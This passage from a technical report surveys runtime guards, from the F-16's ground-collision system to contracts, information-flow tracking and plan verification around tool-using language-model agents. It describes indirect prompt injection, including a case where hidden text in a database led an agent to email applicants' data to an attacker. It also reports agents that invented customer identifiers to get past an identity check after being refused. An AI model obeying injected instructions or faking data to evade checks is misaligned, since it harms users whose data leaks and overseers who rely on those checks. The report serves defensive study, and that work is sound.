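Counting violations alone would favour a shield that blocks almost everything. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) also reports the share of actions each shield allows, which is a better basis for comparison. All these results come from simulations, whose designers know the rules of the simulated world exactly.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best-known example outside simulation is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16. The untrusted controller in this case is the pilot. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain data. If it predicts an imminent crash, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

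In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over at the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

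Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credits the Auto GCAS anti-crash system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. That count leaves out unnecessary interventions and crashes the system failed to prevent, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate or a failure rate. The US Navy will also install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

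Some of the pilots might also have survived without the ground-collision avoidance system. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot who lost consciousness in December 2025 in an F-16 that lacked it. The aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before a wingman's repeated radio calls woke him. But radio calls are not a reliable substitute, since Taiwan lost two other pilots to similar blackouts in 2020 and 2022.

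After another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in 2026, a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash too quickly on the lack of an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). He told NOWnews that Auto GCAS gets its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it can't act if that computer fails.

### When the guard has the wrong picture

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has an unusually easy task because it can use a stored map of terrain that doesn't move, whereas a guard on a car has to detect where pedestrians are.

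Every guard in this section relies on a *world model*, the description of the surroundings that it uses to predict what an action will do. Bloomfield and Rushby divide it into a local model, which records where things are now, and a domain model, which describes how they move. For the braking guard, $d$ and $v$ make up the local model, while the stopping formula and the value of $b$ make up the domain model. Engineers can check the formula, but $d$ may come from a learned vision system. If that system misses a pedestrian 20 m ahead and reports a clear road for 200 m, the guard will apply the formula correctly and still allow the car to accelerate.

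On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, classified her as "other" at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle at 4.2 seconds. The label then alternated between "vehicle" and "other" until 2.7 seconds before impact. It changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "unknown" at 1.5 and "bicycle" again at 1.2.

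Because the labels kept changing, the car's tracking software never correctly predicted her path. There was enough time to stop, since a car travelling at 20 m/s is still 52 m away 2.6 seconds before impact, and the braking guard needs only 36.4 m on a dry road. But a guard that relied on the same tracking software would have had no reliable prediction that she would be in the car's path.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider Uber's method of combining sensors particularly poor. They say that developers now use better methods, but that nobody knows how to assure those either. The stability proofs described earlier don't solve this problem, because a stable network can still give wrong outputs.

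### From a fenced aircraft to a self-driving car

The unmanned aircraft confined to a block of airspace avoids the problem because its guard needs only conventional navigation. The nearest equivalent for a car is automatic emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think engineers could strongly assure a braking system that uses a simple radar and ordinary control software for narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour.

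But such a guard protects against only some dangers. In tests, the American Automobile Association found current emergency braking somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections. The guard may also brake the car unnecessarily, or so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. One argument for such a guard, mentioned by Bloomfield and Rushby, is that it might not need to understand the whole situation, because there are countless ways to get into an accident but only a few things to do in the last second, mainly braking or swerving.

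They compare eight designs for a machine whose perception and control both use AI.

| What the designers add to the AI | What Bloomfield and Rushby conclude |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Not assured |
| A conventional backup guard | Assured, but possibly too crude for a car |
| A guard on actions that uses the AI's own local model | Not assured, because perception errors affect both |
| That action guard and a conventional backup | Assured by the backup, which should have to act less often |
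| An action guard with a separate AI perception system | Not assured, because neither local model is |
| Different AI perception systems feeding one local model, with an action guard | Weakly assured |
| The same, with a conventional backup | Assured by the backup, with better grounds for expecting it to act rarely |
| The same, with several backups for different driving conditions | Assured, if the detector that selects the backup is assured |

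The strong guarantee always comes from a conventional backup, and the other layers are meant to keep that backup from acting too often. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a cardboard box on the road. The main AI system recognises the box and plans to drive over it, but the backup detects only an unknown object and would brake hard at the last moment. A separate AI safety system could change lanes earlier as a precaution, so the backup would not need to brake. Nobody has to prove that this middle layer always works, because the backup can still act if it fails.

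Nuclear power stations have a similar arrangement. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and an assured shutdown system takes over if both fail. The limitation system matters because shutdowns are disruptive and expensive. In a car, the layers also have to work together, so the main system may have to avoid a safe manoeuvre that would trigger the emergency brakes.

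Using several backups could reduce false alarms further. Radar and hard braking may suit dense traffic, while on a highway it would be better to look further ahead and slow down early. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest defining narrow sets of driving conditions, which they call micro-ODDs (for "operational design domain"), each with its own backup. The detector that recognises the current conditions then becomes part of the trusted base. They expect its task to be simple enough to assure, but offer no experiment to test this.

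"Assured" also means less for the car than for the aircraft. The aircraft's contract is to stay inside the fence, and its guard can fully check whether it does. The car's backup can be assured to brake for large objects straight ahead, but the public expects the car not to hit anyone, whatever direction they come from. Extra AI layers probably help with the remaining cases, but they need the same kind of evidence as deploying the model directly would.

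### What aviation standards accept

In aviation, less trusted software can already give commands to more trusted software. In Sha's example, an autopilot meets Level A, the strictest level of the software standard DO-178B, while the guidance system that commands it is too complex to reach more than Level C. The flight-control system as a whole still has to meet Level A, so the designers have to show that bad guidance can't make the autopilot do something catastrophic.

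Bloomfield and Rushby note that ASTM F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses using conventional guards to check complex components while they operate. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls this approach a near-term path to certification for autonomous controllers. It also cautions that designers still need some confidence in the main controller, which the guard should supplement. The safety theorems don't require this, but it makes sense in practice because a poor controller relies on the guard constantly, giving any flaw in the guard many more chances to cause a failure.

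Military developers are already testing AI pilots in the air. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports flights of F-16s equipped for AI control, with a human supervising.

Regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decide whether civil aircraft may use a learned controller. An industry guideline can recommend an architecture, but that doesn't establish that either regulator would accept a learned controller on a passenger aircraft because it has a guard. If the safety case doesn't rely on the controller, the manufacturer would have to show that the guard, the fallback and their sensors together meet the usual limit of about one catastrophic failure in $10^9$ flight hours.

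## What do contracts achieve around language models that use tools?

A car's guard has to predict what a command will do to a moving machine. A guard around a language-model agent usually has an easier job, because the agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to run a named function with named arguments. A refund might arrive as the function "refund" with an account number and an amount. The model may write pages of reasoning first, but the reasoning has no outside effect until it leads to a call. The guard can therefore ignore it and check a short record, as the payment guard did. (The agent's written replies are an exception, since they can do harm without any call.)

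### One refund, from proposal to verdict

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give a small example. Their contract for a customer-service agent requires an approval, forbids any refund before the approval and limits each refund to 42 dollars. Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, can express this as

$$(\neg\,\mathrm{refund}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathrm{approval})\ \land\ \mathsf{G}(\mathrm{refund}\Rightarrow \mathrm{amount}\le 42)$$

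Here $\mathsf{U}$ means "until" and $\mathsf{G}$ means "always".

Suppose the approval has happened and the agent proposes a refund of 50 dollars. The guard intercepts the call before the refund tool runs and evaluates the basic conditions. It finds that the call is a refund and that the amount is more than 42 dollars. Nothing the agent does later could make this history satisfy the formula, so the guard blocks the call. It also removes the call from its history so a refund that never happened doesn't affect later checks. The agent then receives a message that identifies the contract and explains the refusal, and it can propose something else. For other contracts, the guard might redirect the call to a safer tool or refer it to a person.

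No model helps decide whether a refund is allowed, and the same induction as for the payment guard shows that no refund above 42 dollars or before the approval gets through, whatever the agent proposes. The limit applies to each refund separately, so a second contract would have to limit the number of refunds. The notation can express such a contract because the guard keeps counters.

### Tracking where data came from

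In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The resulting tool call may look ordinary. For example, an email agent is supposed to send email, and the guard can't tell from the address alone whether the user or an attacker chose the recipient.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, deals with this by splitting the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the data the tools return. It writes a short Python program containing all the steps. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

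*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to message Bob about a meeting. The program reads a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's address in it, and sends the message to that address. An instruction hidden in the channel can't add a step, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the channel. But it might make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore also runs a policy before each tool call that checks where the arguments came from. One policy allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source.

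The design aims at two properties. Untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches run but can't add new ones, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, and no call that breaks a policy goes through. Both properties follow from how CaMeL works if the interpreter is correct. This is an argument about the design, not a machine-checked proof like those in *Containment Verification*. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL's developers named the lack of formality as a limitation.

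Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in the results of tool calls. They divided the tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks per model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When every agent used CaMeL, these rates fell to 0.5% and 0.4%. For Claude Fable 5, the rate fell from 1.5% to zero.

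GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it immune, because other researchers who adapted their attacks to the target have broken every frontier model they tested. For a model like GPT-5.5, this benchmark can't measure how much protection CaMeL adds. The case for CaMeL then rests on control-flow integrity, which doesn't depend on how sophisticated the attack is.

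CaMeL also made agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent divides professional tasks among four specialists, it lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 was 13.4 points. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for data it has never seen. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance in its original AgentDojo tests as comparable to an unprotected agent's, so the loss probably varies a lot between tasks and models.

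These runs had no data policies switched on, so they tested only control-flow integrity, and their completion figures don't account for tasks that policies would have blocked. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 tasks, and its policies blocked at least 17 of the others. Since there were no attacks, many of these blocks were probably false alarms. For example, a policy may require that the recipient and amount of a payment never come from untrusted data. This stops fraud, but it also stops the agent from paying an invoice at the user's request, because the account number is in the invoice. Nikolaou and colleagues didn't test an unwrapped agent for comparison, so the loss in completed tasks is unknown.

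FIDES also applies information-flow control to agents, and Xiao and colleagues group it with CaMeL. Their own guard against injection attacks is simpler and doesn't require a second model. It treats a value as untrusted if it appears in a tool's output but not in the user's request, and blocks calls that would act on that value unless it is on a list of legitimate targets. In replays of recorded AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the guard reduced successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 72.6% to 71.8%.

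That small loss is probably an underestimate, because the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment wouldn't have. The method also fails to track information that a model has reworded. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others changed its written answer.

### When one agent instructs another

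CaMeL's guarantee for one agent doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The coordinating agent and the database agent wrote the same programs as they did without the attack. But the coordinator put the summary, including its hidden text, into its written instruction to a notification agent. That agent's privileged model treats such instructions as trusted because the coordinator is its user. The model took the hidden text as part of the request and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

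Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem arises in any hierarchy that has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, if users can request any simple chain of calls. Some request will then let untrusted data shape another agent's program, even if every agent has control-flow integrity on its own. All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in the benchmark worked this way.

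The remedy sends each instruction through two channels. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only a message, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. Everything else is in variables that this model can't read. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded against any of the five models, but completion on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average.

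### Rules for single calls

Designers can also write rules about individual tool calls, without tracking data through the run. A rule in AgentSpec has a trigger, conditions on the current situation and an action. For example, a rule might apply to every file deletion, check whether the file is outside the project folder, and block the call if it is. Progent limits an agent's privileges, though Xiao and colleagues place it among the systems that track data and privileges over a run.

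*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and all hazardous actions by agents in physical environments. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026), who developed a rival system, report less favourable results from a later test of AgentSpec on 50 simulated airline-service tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, violations of the airline's policy fell from 29 to 8 and task completion rose from 48% to 60%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, violations fell only from 28 to 21. On 43 longer tasks involving files, documents and a terminal, violations rose from 33 to 35.

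A guard of this kind enforces its own rules exactly, so the remaining violations presumably involve requirements its rules didn't cover. He et al. counted violations against the formal rules of their own system, and they had less reason to perfect AgentSpec's rules than their own. The results may therefore reflect the choice of rules more than AgentSpec itself.

### Rules for whole sequences

Some violations can't be detected by checking each call separately. For example, a rule may forbid issuing a refund before a policy check, or making a third transfer. Xiao and colleagues constructed four runs in which every call was legitimate by itself, but the order, history or number of calls broke a rule. Their guard caught all four violations, none of which a guard without memory can catch.

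They also tested it on SOPBench, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. SOPBench covers customer service in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. Each domain has a written procedure under which the agent should complete some tasks and refuse others.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
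| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% |
| Temporal contracts | 90% | 98% |

The second model blocked as many forbidden tasks as the contracts did, but it also blocked most permitted ones. On tasks with ten or more constraints, prompted agents completed only 18% of what they were allowed to do.

With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted agents blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%. Task completion under the contracts fell from 90% to 68%. A wrapper should work this way, with a weaker model getting less useful work done while the contract still determines what the guard stops.

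A guard can prevent an action by refusing a call, but it can't make the agent act. For example, a rule might require the agent to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. An open ticket isn't a violation until the run ends, because the agent may still deal with it before then. Xiao and colleagues' guard reminds the agent at the end of the run and records a failure if the ticket stays open.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, can detect such omissions earlier because CaMeL's program exists before any tool runs. CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite model of its possible paths, and a model checker searches those paths for violations of temporal rules. If it finds one, the privileged model receives the offending path and tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it may reject a safe program, but it won't miss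 a violation because of how often a loop runs.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty plans for an agent that handles computer-security alerts. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only one. The researchers had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so these results confirm that the method works as intended but don't measure how often such faults occur. In four further tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the faulty plans, in one case after a request to skip an approval because time was short. CaMeLoT rejected all four.

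### Verified plans with a guard behind them

Soteria, He and colleagues' system, also checks a plan before the agent acts. In their example, an airline allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. The agent's plan looks up the reservation, checks the age of the booking and cancels if it is recent enough. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, which rejects it because the plan could cancel without checking for flown flights. The planning model then gets a description of the error and tries again, up to eight times.

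Dafny checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck and that no path breaks the policy. These proofs assume that the tools behave as described. They also cover only the plan, and the model carrying it out may not follow it. Sometimes no plan passes, and Soteria then uses the best partly verified one. A guard therefore checks every call again at run time.

He and colleagues measured the effects of plan verification and the guard on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, agents committed 13 violations with unverified plans, 10 with verified plans, and none with the guard. With Gemini 3 Flash, the counts were 27, 24 and zero. The verified plan is more useful after the guard blocks a call, because it shows the agent another way to finish the task.

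The next table gives their results for Claude Opus 4.6. Toolathlon is the set of longer tasks mentioned above.

| Benchmark | Wrapper | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation | All tasks without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | None | 64.0% | 52.0% | 82.0% |
| | AgentSpec | 62.0% | 56.0% | 86.0% |
| | Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Retail, 114 tasks | None | 53.5% | 46.5% | 87.7% |
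| | AgentSpec | 44.7% | 37.7% | 88.6% |
| | Soteria | 90.4% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Toolathlon, 43 tasks | None | 30.2% | 11.6% | 55.8% |
| | AgentSpec | 27.9% | 9.3% | 46.5% |
| | Soteria | 18.6% | 18.6% | 100% |

I put little weight on the 100% figures, because Soteria's guard enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations, so any other result would have meant a bug. The completion rates are more informative. The rise from 53.5% to 90.4% on the retail tasks is too large to be explained by blocking bad calls, since 87.7% of the unwrapped runs had no violation. Soteria also gives the agent a library of ready-made procedures for each domain, and these better instructions probably account for much of the improvement.

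Safety and usefulness need not conflict, according to He and colleagues. On Toolathlon, however, Opus 4.6 completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it, although more of those it completed were free of violations. Whether that is a loss depends on how much the violations matter, and a simple count weights them all equally. For example, Xiao and colleagues found that 97–99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs on a related benchmark broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which few customers would consider as bad as a wrongful cancellation.

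Other agents perform poorly when blocked. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service tasks in which a guard stopped up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, agents invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check and got stuck in a loop of failed attempts. The study used two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and nobody has replicated its figures.

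Agent-C, another system in the survey, replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one while the model is writing it. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. The difference between the two studies suggests that a guard around an agent needs a useful fallback, but the studies used models too different to confirm this.

### Proof, monitoring and another model's opinion

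Papers about these systems use words like "verify" and "guard" loosely. Dantas and colleagues make the differences easier to see by sorting their 38 studies by when the check happens and what it relies on. The table regroups some of their examples by what the check relies on.

| Basis of the verdict | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or exhaustive check before the run | AgentProof, VeriPlan, VeriGuard | Needs a finite plan, workflow or policy in advance |
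| Fixed rules checked during the run | AgentSpec, Agent-C | Covers only the next step or a few steps |
| Statistical model of the agent's past behaviour | ProbGuard | Gives a probability of a violation |
| Another language model's judgement | Self-Refine, a plan checker with a model as judge | No formal guarantee |

VeriGuard combines the approaches in the first two rows. A language model writes the code for a policy, a verifier checks the code before deployment, and the verified policy then monitors the agent. Soteria and CaMeLoT, which aren't in the survey, also combine a check of the plan with checks during the run.

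A system described as using formal logic may not enforce anything formally. VerifyLLM uses temporal logic to look for errors in robots' plans, but a prompted language model does the checking, about five actions at a time. LogicGuard has a critic that proposes rules in temporal logic, then passes them to the agent as ordinary-language advice that the agent can ignore.

Of the 15 studies the survey puts under verification, nine use formal methods, four are benchmarks and two rely on a model's judgement. Dantas and colleagues grade nine principal claims in the field and give seven the lowest rating for certainty, usually because a claim rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

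### Who writes the rules?

In most of these systems, a language model writes the first draft of the rules. For Soteria, a model turned each written policy into formulas, which He and colleagues then compared with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 to 41 formulas. When they later audited the test results, they still found wrong or missing rules. A company that wraps its own agent has no benchmark results to audit, so it would need another way to find such mistakes.

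Xiao and colleagues measured how much their rules left out. A model had drafted these rules too, and people had reviewed them. In a replay of 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs that broke the procedures, the guard caught 75.1%. Giving it perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded raised this only to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining quarter to violations that the contracts didn't cover, rather than to the guard misapplying its rules.

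People can leave gaps as well. One rule in Nikolaou and colleagues' security scenario is described as "Human approval before strong action", but its formula requires only that the agent has *requested* approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. A plan that sends the request and then acts without checking the answer satisfies the formula. Their example of a safe plan does this, so it is safe only if the request tool waits for a yes and stops the run after a no.

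CaMeLoT can use a model to extract rules from a user's prompt, such as that one action must come before another. The model chooses from ten fixed forms instead of writing logical formulas itself, and ordinary code then rejects unknown tools and produces the formula. This prevents malformed rules, but the model can still choose the wrong form or overlook a requirement. CaMeL has a similar weakness, because its privileged model writes a program based on its interpretation of the request. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't change that program, but not that the program does what the user wanted.

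A user's wishes can also conflict with the organisation's rules, as when the user in the security scenario asked to skip the approval. The rule was useful there because the user could not change it.

In tests, models often get the meaning wrong when they write formal descriptions without help. Dantas and colleagues cite the Planetarium benchmark, in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is old, and planning problems aren't safety rules, so these figures may not apply to current systems writing safety rules. But GPT-5.5's 48% on program specifications, mentioned earlier, is also far too low for anyone to use such rules without review.

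If a model writes a rule before deployment, the guard still enforces that rule exactly, whatever the agent does, but whether the rule expresses the policy depends on the model. Human review shifts some of that dependence to the reviewers. If a model has to interpret a rule during the run, for example to decide whether an email is "confidential", every verdict depends on that model, and an attacker can try to influence it through the email. The model can also make a new mistake on each call, whereas a flawed written rule stays the same until someone corrects it, so people can look for the flaw before deployment.

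## Which harms can a contract cover?

If a rule requires only that approval be requested when its authors meant that it be granted, a careful reviewer can fix the wording. Other gaps are harder to close. Some rules can't be enforced by any guard that watches a single run of a program, however well they are worded. A guard could enforce others if someone could write down the test it should apply.

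### Rules a guard can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and stop the program. Such a monitor can use only the current run, and it must reject a run based on the steps so far. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* list these two restrictions alongside Anderson's reference monitor.

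A monitor with these restrictions can enforce only *safety properties*, rules to the effect that nothing bad happens. To make this precise, let $P$ be the set of runs that obey the rule and $\sigma$ any run, possibly an endless one. Write $\sigma_{\le i}$ for its first $i$ steps and $\tau$ for any way of continuing. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$\sigma\notin P\ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall\tau:\ \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau\notin P$$

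A monitor can enforce a rule without stopping legitimate runs only if every run that breaks the rule reaches a step after which nothing can put it right. Suppose the monitor stops a bad run when the program attempts step $i$. It would also stop every other run that begins with the same $i$ steps, because it has no information that distinguishes them. If one of those runs would have gone on to obey the rule, the monitor has stopped a legitimate run.

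The payment agent's budget is a safety property, since no later payment can undo an overspend. Rules that depend on past events are also safety properties. Basin et al. (2012) give the example of history-based access control. Under such a rule, a consultant who has read one bank's files might lose access to its competitor's.

"Every customer gets an answer" is not a safety property. A customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow, so the monitor never reaches a step at which it should intervene, and stopping the agent would guarantee that no answer comes. That is why the guard that Xiao and colleagues built could remind an agent about an open ticket but could not close the ticket itself.

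Adding a deadline to a requirement sets a point after which it can no longer be met, but this doesn't help a monitor much. "Every customer gets an answer within an hour" is violated when the hour ends without an answer, and the monitor can't stop time from passing. It could enforce "no payments after five o'clock", because it can block a payment.

### Guards that hold back or add actions

Most guards in this report can do more than stop the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analysed monitors that can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action of their own.

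Suppose a travel agent run by a model must book both a flight and a hotel, or neither. If it books the flight first, it breaks the rule until it also books the hotel. A monitor that can only stop the program must either stop the agent from booking the flight, which prevents every trip, or allow the booking and risk the agent never booking the hotel.

A monitor that can edit the agent's actions holds back the flight booking until the agent also requests the hotel, then sends both. If the agent never requests the hotel, the monitor sends neither. If it can hold back actions without limit, a monitor can enforce all safety properties and some rules that require something good to happen.

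That power is often unrealistic. The agent has to carry on as if the flight were booked, and it may need the real arrival time to choose a hotel night, so the monitor would have to supply a convincing substitute. Tether, which runs an agent's commands in a disposable layer, can do this for files because a copy of a file behaves like the file. There is no such copy of an airline, or of a car that needs to brake now.

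Inserting actions has a similar limit. A monitor could send every waiting customer to a human colleague at the end of the hour, but it couldn't insert the right answers to their questions. If a simple component could produce them, the model would be unnecessary.

### Secrecy depends on what would have happened otherwise

A clinic's agent can read test results and writes to patients about appointments. It sends one patient the message "Please come on Tuesday." If the agent offers everyone Tuesday, the message reveals nothing about the test result. But if it offers Tuesday after a positive test and Thursday after a negative one, anyone who has noticed the pattern can infer the result from the day.

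The patient's run may look exactly the same in both clinics. What makes one of them leak is what the agent would have written if the result had been different. A strict secrecy rule therefore compares runs. Let $\Pi$ be the set of runs the system can produce, $\mathrm{in}(\sigma)$ the inputs that aren't secret and $\mathrm{out}(\sigma)$ everything an outsider can observe:

$$\forall\sigma,\sigma'\in\Pi:\quad \mathrm{in}(\sigma)=\mathrm{in}(\sigma')\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{out}(\sigma)=\mathrm{out}(\sigma')$$

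Secrecy requires that an outsider observe the same thing in any two runs that differ only in their secrets. This condition compares two runs, but a monitor has only one. It also isn't a property in Schneider's sense, because a single run can't satisfy or violate it on its own.

A monitor can still prevent leaks by being stricter than the rule, for example by blocking every message from an agent that has opened a test result. Systems that track where data came from, such as CaMeL, are more selective, but they can also block messages that leak nothing. If the agent's program computed "Tuesday" from a table that includes the result, a strict tracker blocks the message even in the clinic where every patient gets Tuesday and the message reveals nothing about the result.

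An agent can also leak information by not sending a message. If it writes only to patients with a positive test, the others learn their result from receiving nothing, and the guard has no message to block in their runs. Having the guard send something to every patient fixes this, but it means designing the clinic's routine around the guard.

Analysing the program before it runs can be more exact, because the analysis can cover all possible runs together. This works for a short script. But when the model itself chooses each message, the analysis has to cover a large neural network, and the proofs available for such networks are far too narrow.

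### Harms that depend on meaning

Schneider's theorem doesn't rule out a ban on lying, because a false statement is a bad step that happens at a definite moment and can't be unsent. But to enforce the ban, the guard would need a test for falsehood.

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 14 days and a model answers its customers. A guard can block "You have 30 days" by comparing the number with a table. "There's no rush, most people wait until after the holidays" contains no number and may be true, but a customer who relies on it will miss the deadline. Nobody can list all the sentences that would have this effect. A guard that checked meaning would need its own language model, and its decisions would depend on that model's weights.

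The guard also needs facts about the world. However well it understands English, it can't check "The pharmacy is open" without the opening hours and the current time.

Manipulation is harder still to cover, because every sentence in a manipulative message can be true. Suppose a sales agent writes to a recently widowed man: "You were so happy the last time you bought a new car. This offer ends tonight." To most customers this is ordinary advertising. The harm depends on the man's state of mind and on why the agent chose those words for him, neither of which appears in the message. A company can use a contract to ban tactics that often accompany manipulation, such as offers that expire within two days, but an agent can obey the ban and still exploit the man's grief.

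Advice can be good or bad depending on something the person never mentioned. "Take ibuprofen for the pain" is reasonable for many adults but dangerous for someone with kidney disease. The guard could require the agent to ask first about kidney disease and every other condition on a list, which would make the advice safer, but only for conditions somebody thought to list.

Designers can sometimes avoid these difficulties by narrowing the task. A morphine pump's guard doesn't need to assess the patient's pain, because the contract limits the dose per hour. A clinic could have its model choose among leaflets written by doctors instead of composing advice. The guard can then guarantee that no unreviewed text reaches a patient. The model may still choose the wrong leaflet, and patients lose the open-ended conversation that made the model attractive.

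Bloomfield and Rushby point out that fault tolerance, the strategy behind guards, needs well-defined requirements, because without them designers can't recognise when the system has entered an erroneous state. They also warn that once AI takes over work that needs language and judgement, its failures can harm people's wellbeing, their relationships and society. Well-defined requirements are scarcest for these harms.

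### Permitted steps that add up to harm

A company lets an agent answer questions about pay, but only with averages over at least five people. Someone asks for the average salary in a team of ten and gets 52,000. Then they ask for the average without Ana and get 50,000. Both answers obey the rule, and together they give Ana's salary:

$$10\times 52{,}000-9\times 50{,}000=70{,}000$$

A guard that records past questions could refuse the second one, if its designers thought to forbid questions about groups that differ by only a few people. Two colleagues could still ask one question each and compare answers, unless the guard keeps a single record for the whole company. Even then, someone might get the second figure from another source, such as a manager's slide.

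Harm can also build up across unrelated agents. Suppose 1,000 homes each have an agent that charges the family car, under a contract that allows at most 7 kW. The agents all find that electricity is cheapest at 2 a.m., so they start charging together and draw 7 MW from a substation built for 5 MW, even though no agent has broken its contract and no guard has failed. A guard at the substation could enforce a limit on the total, and that rule is easy to write once someone notices it's needed.

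Preventing accumulated harm is often a safety property. A guard can still miss such harm because it is in the wrong place, stores too little history, or was designed by people who didn't foresee the combination of actions. Unforeseen combinations are the hardest of these problems because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of actions.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures from system failures, in which parts that each meet their requirements interact in ways nobody anticipated. Their examples include the accident at Three Mile Island and the banking collapse of 2008. They often attribute system failures to designers drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly and leaving out the people and institutions around the machine. Designers can make this mistake more easily with a model that talks, because it becomes involved in far more of people's lives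 than they may have planned for.

Hazard analysis can find some of these interactions in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied one such method to a system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised social hazards in both. Bloomfield and Rushby still concentrate on component failures, because current AI is unreliable enough to cause many of them.

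### A model of the world, a specification and a verifier

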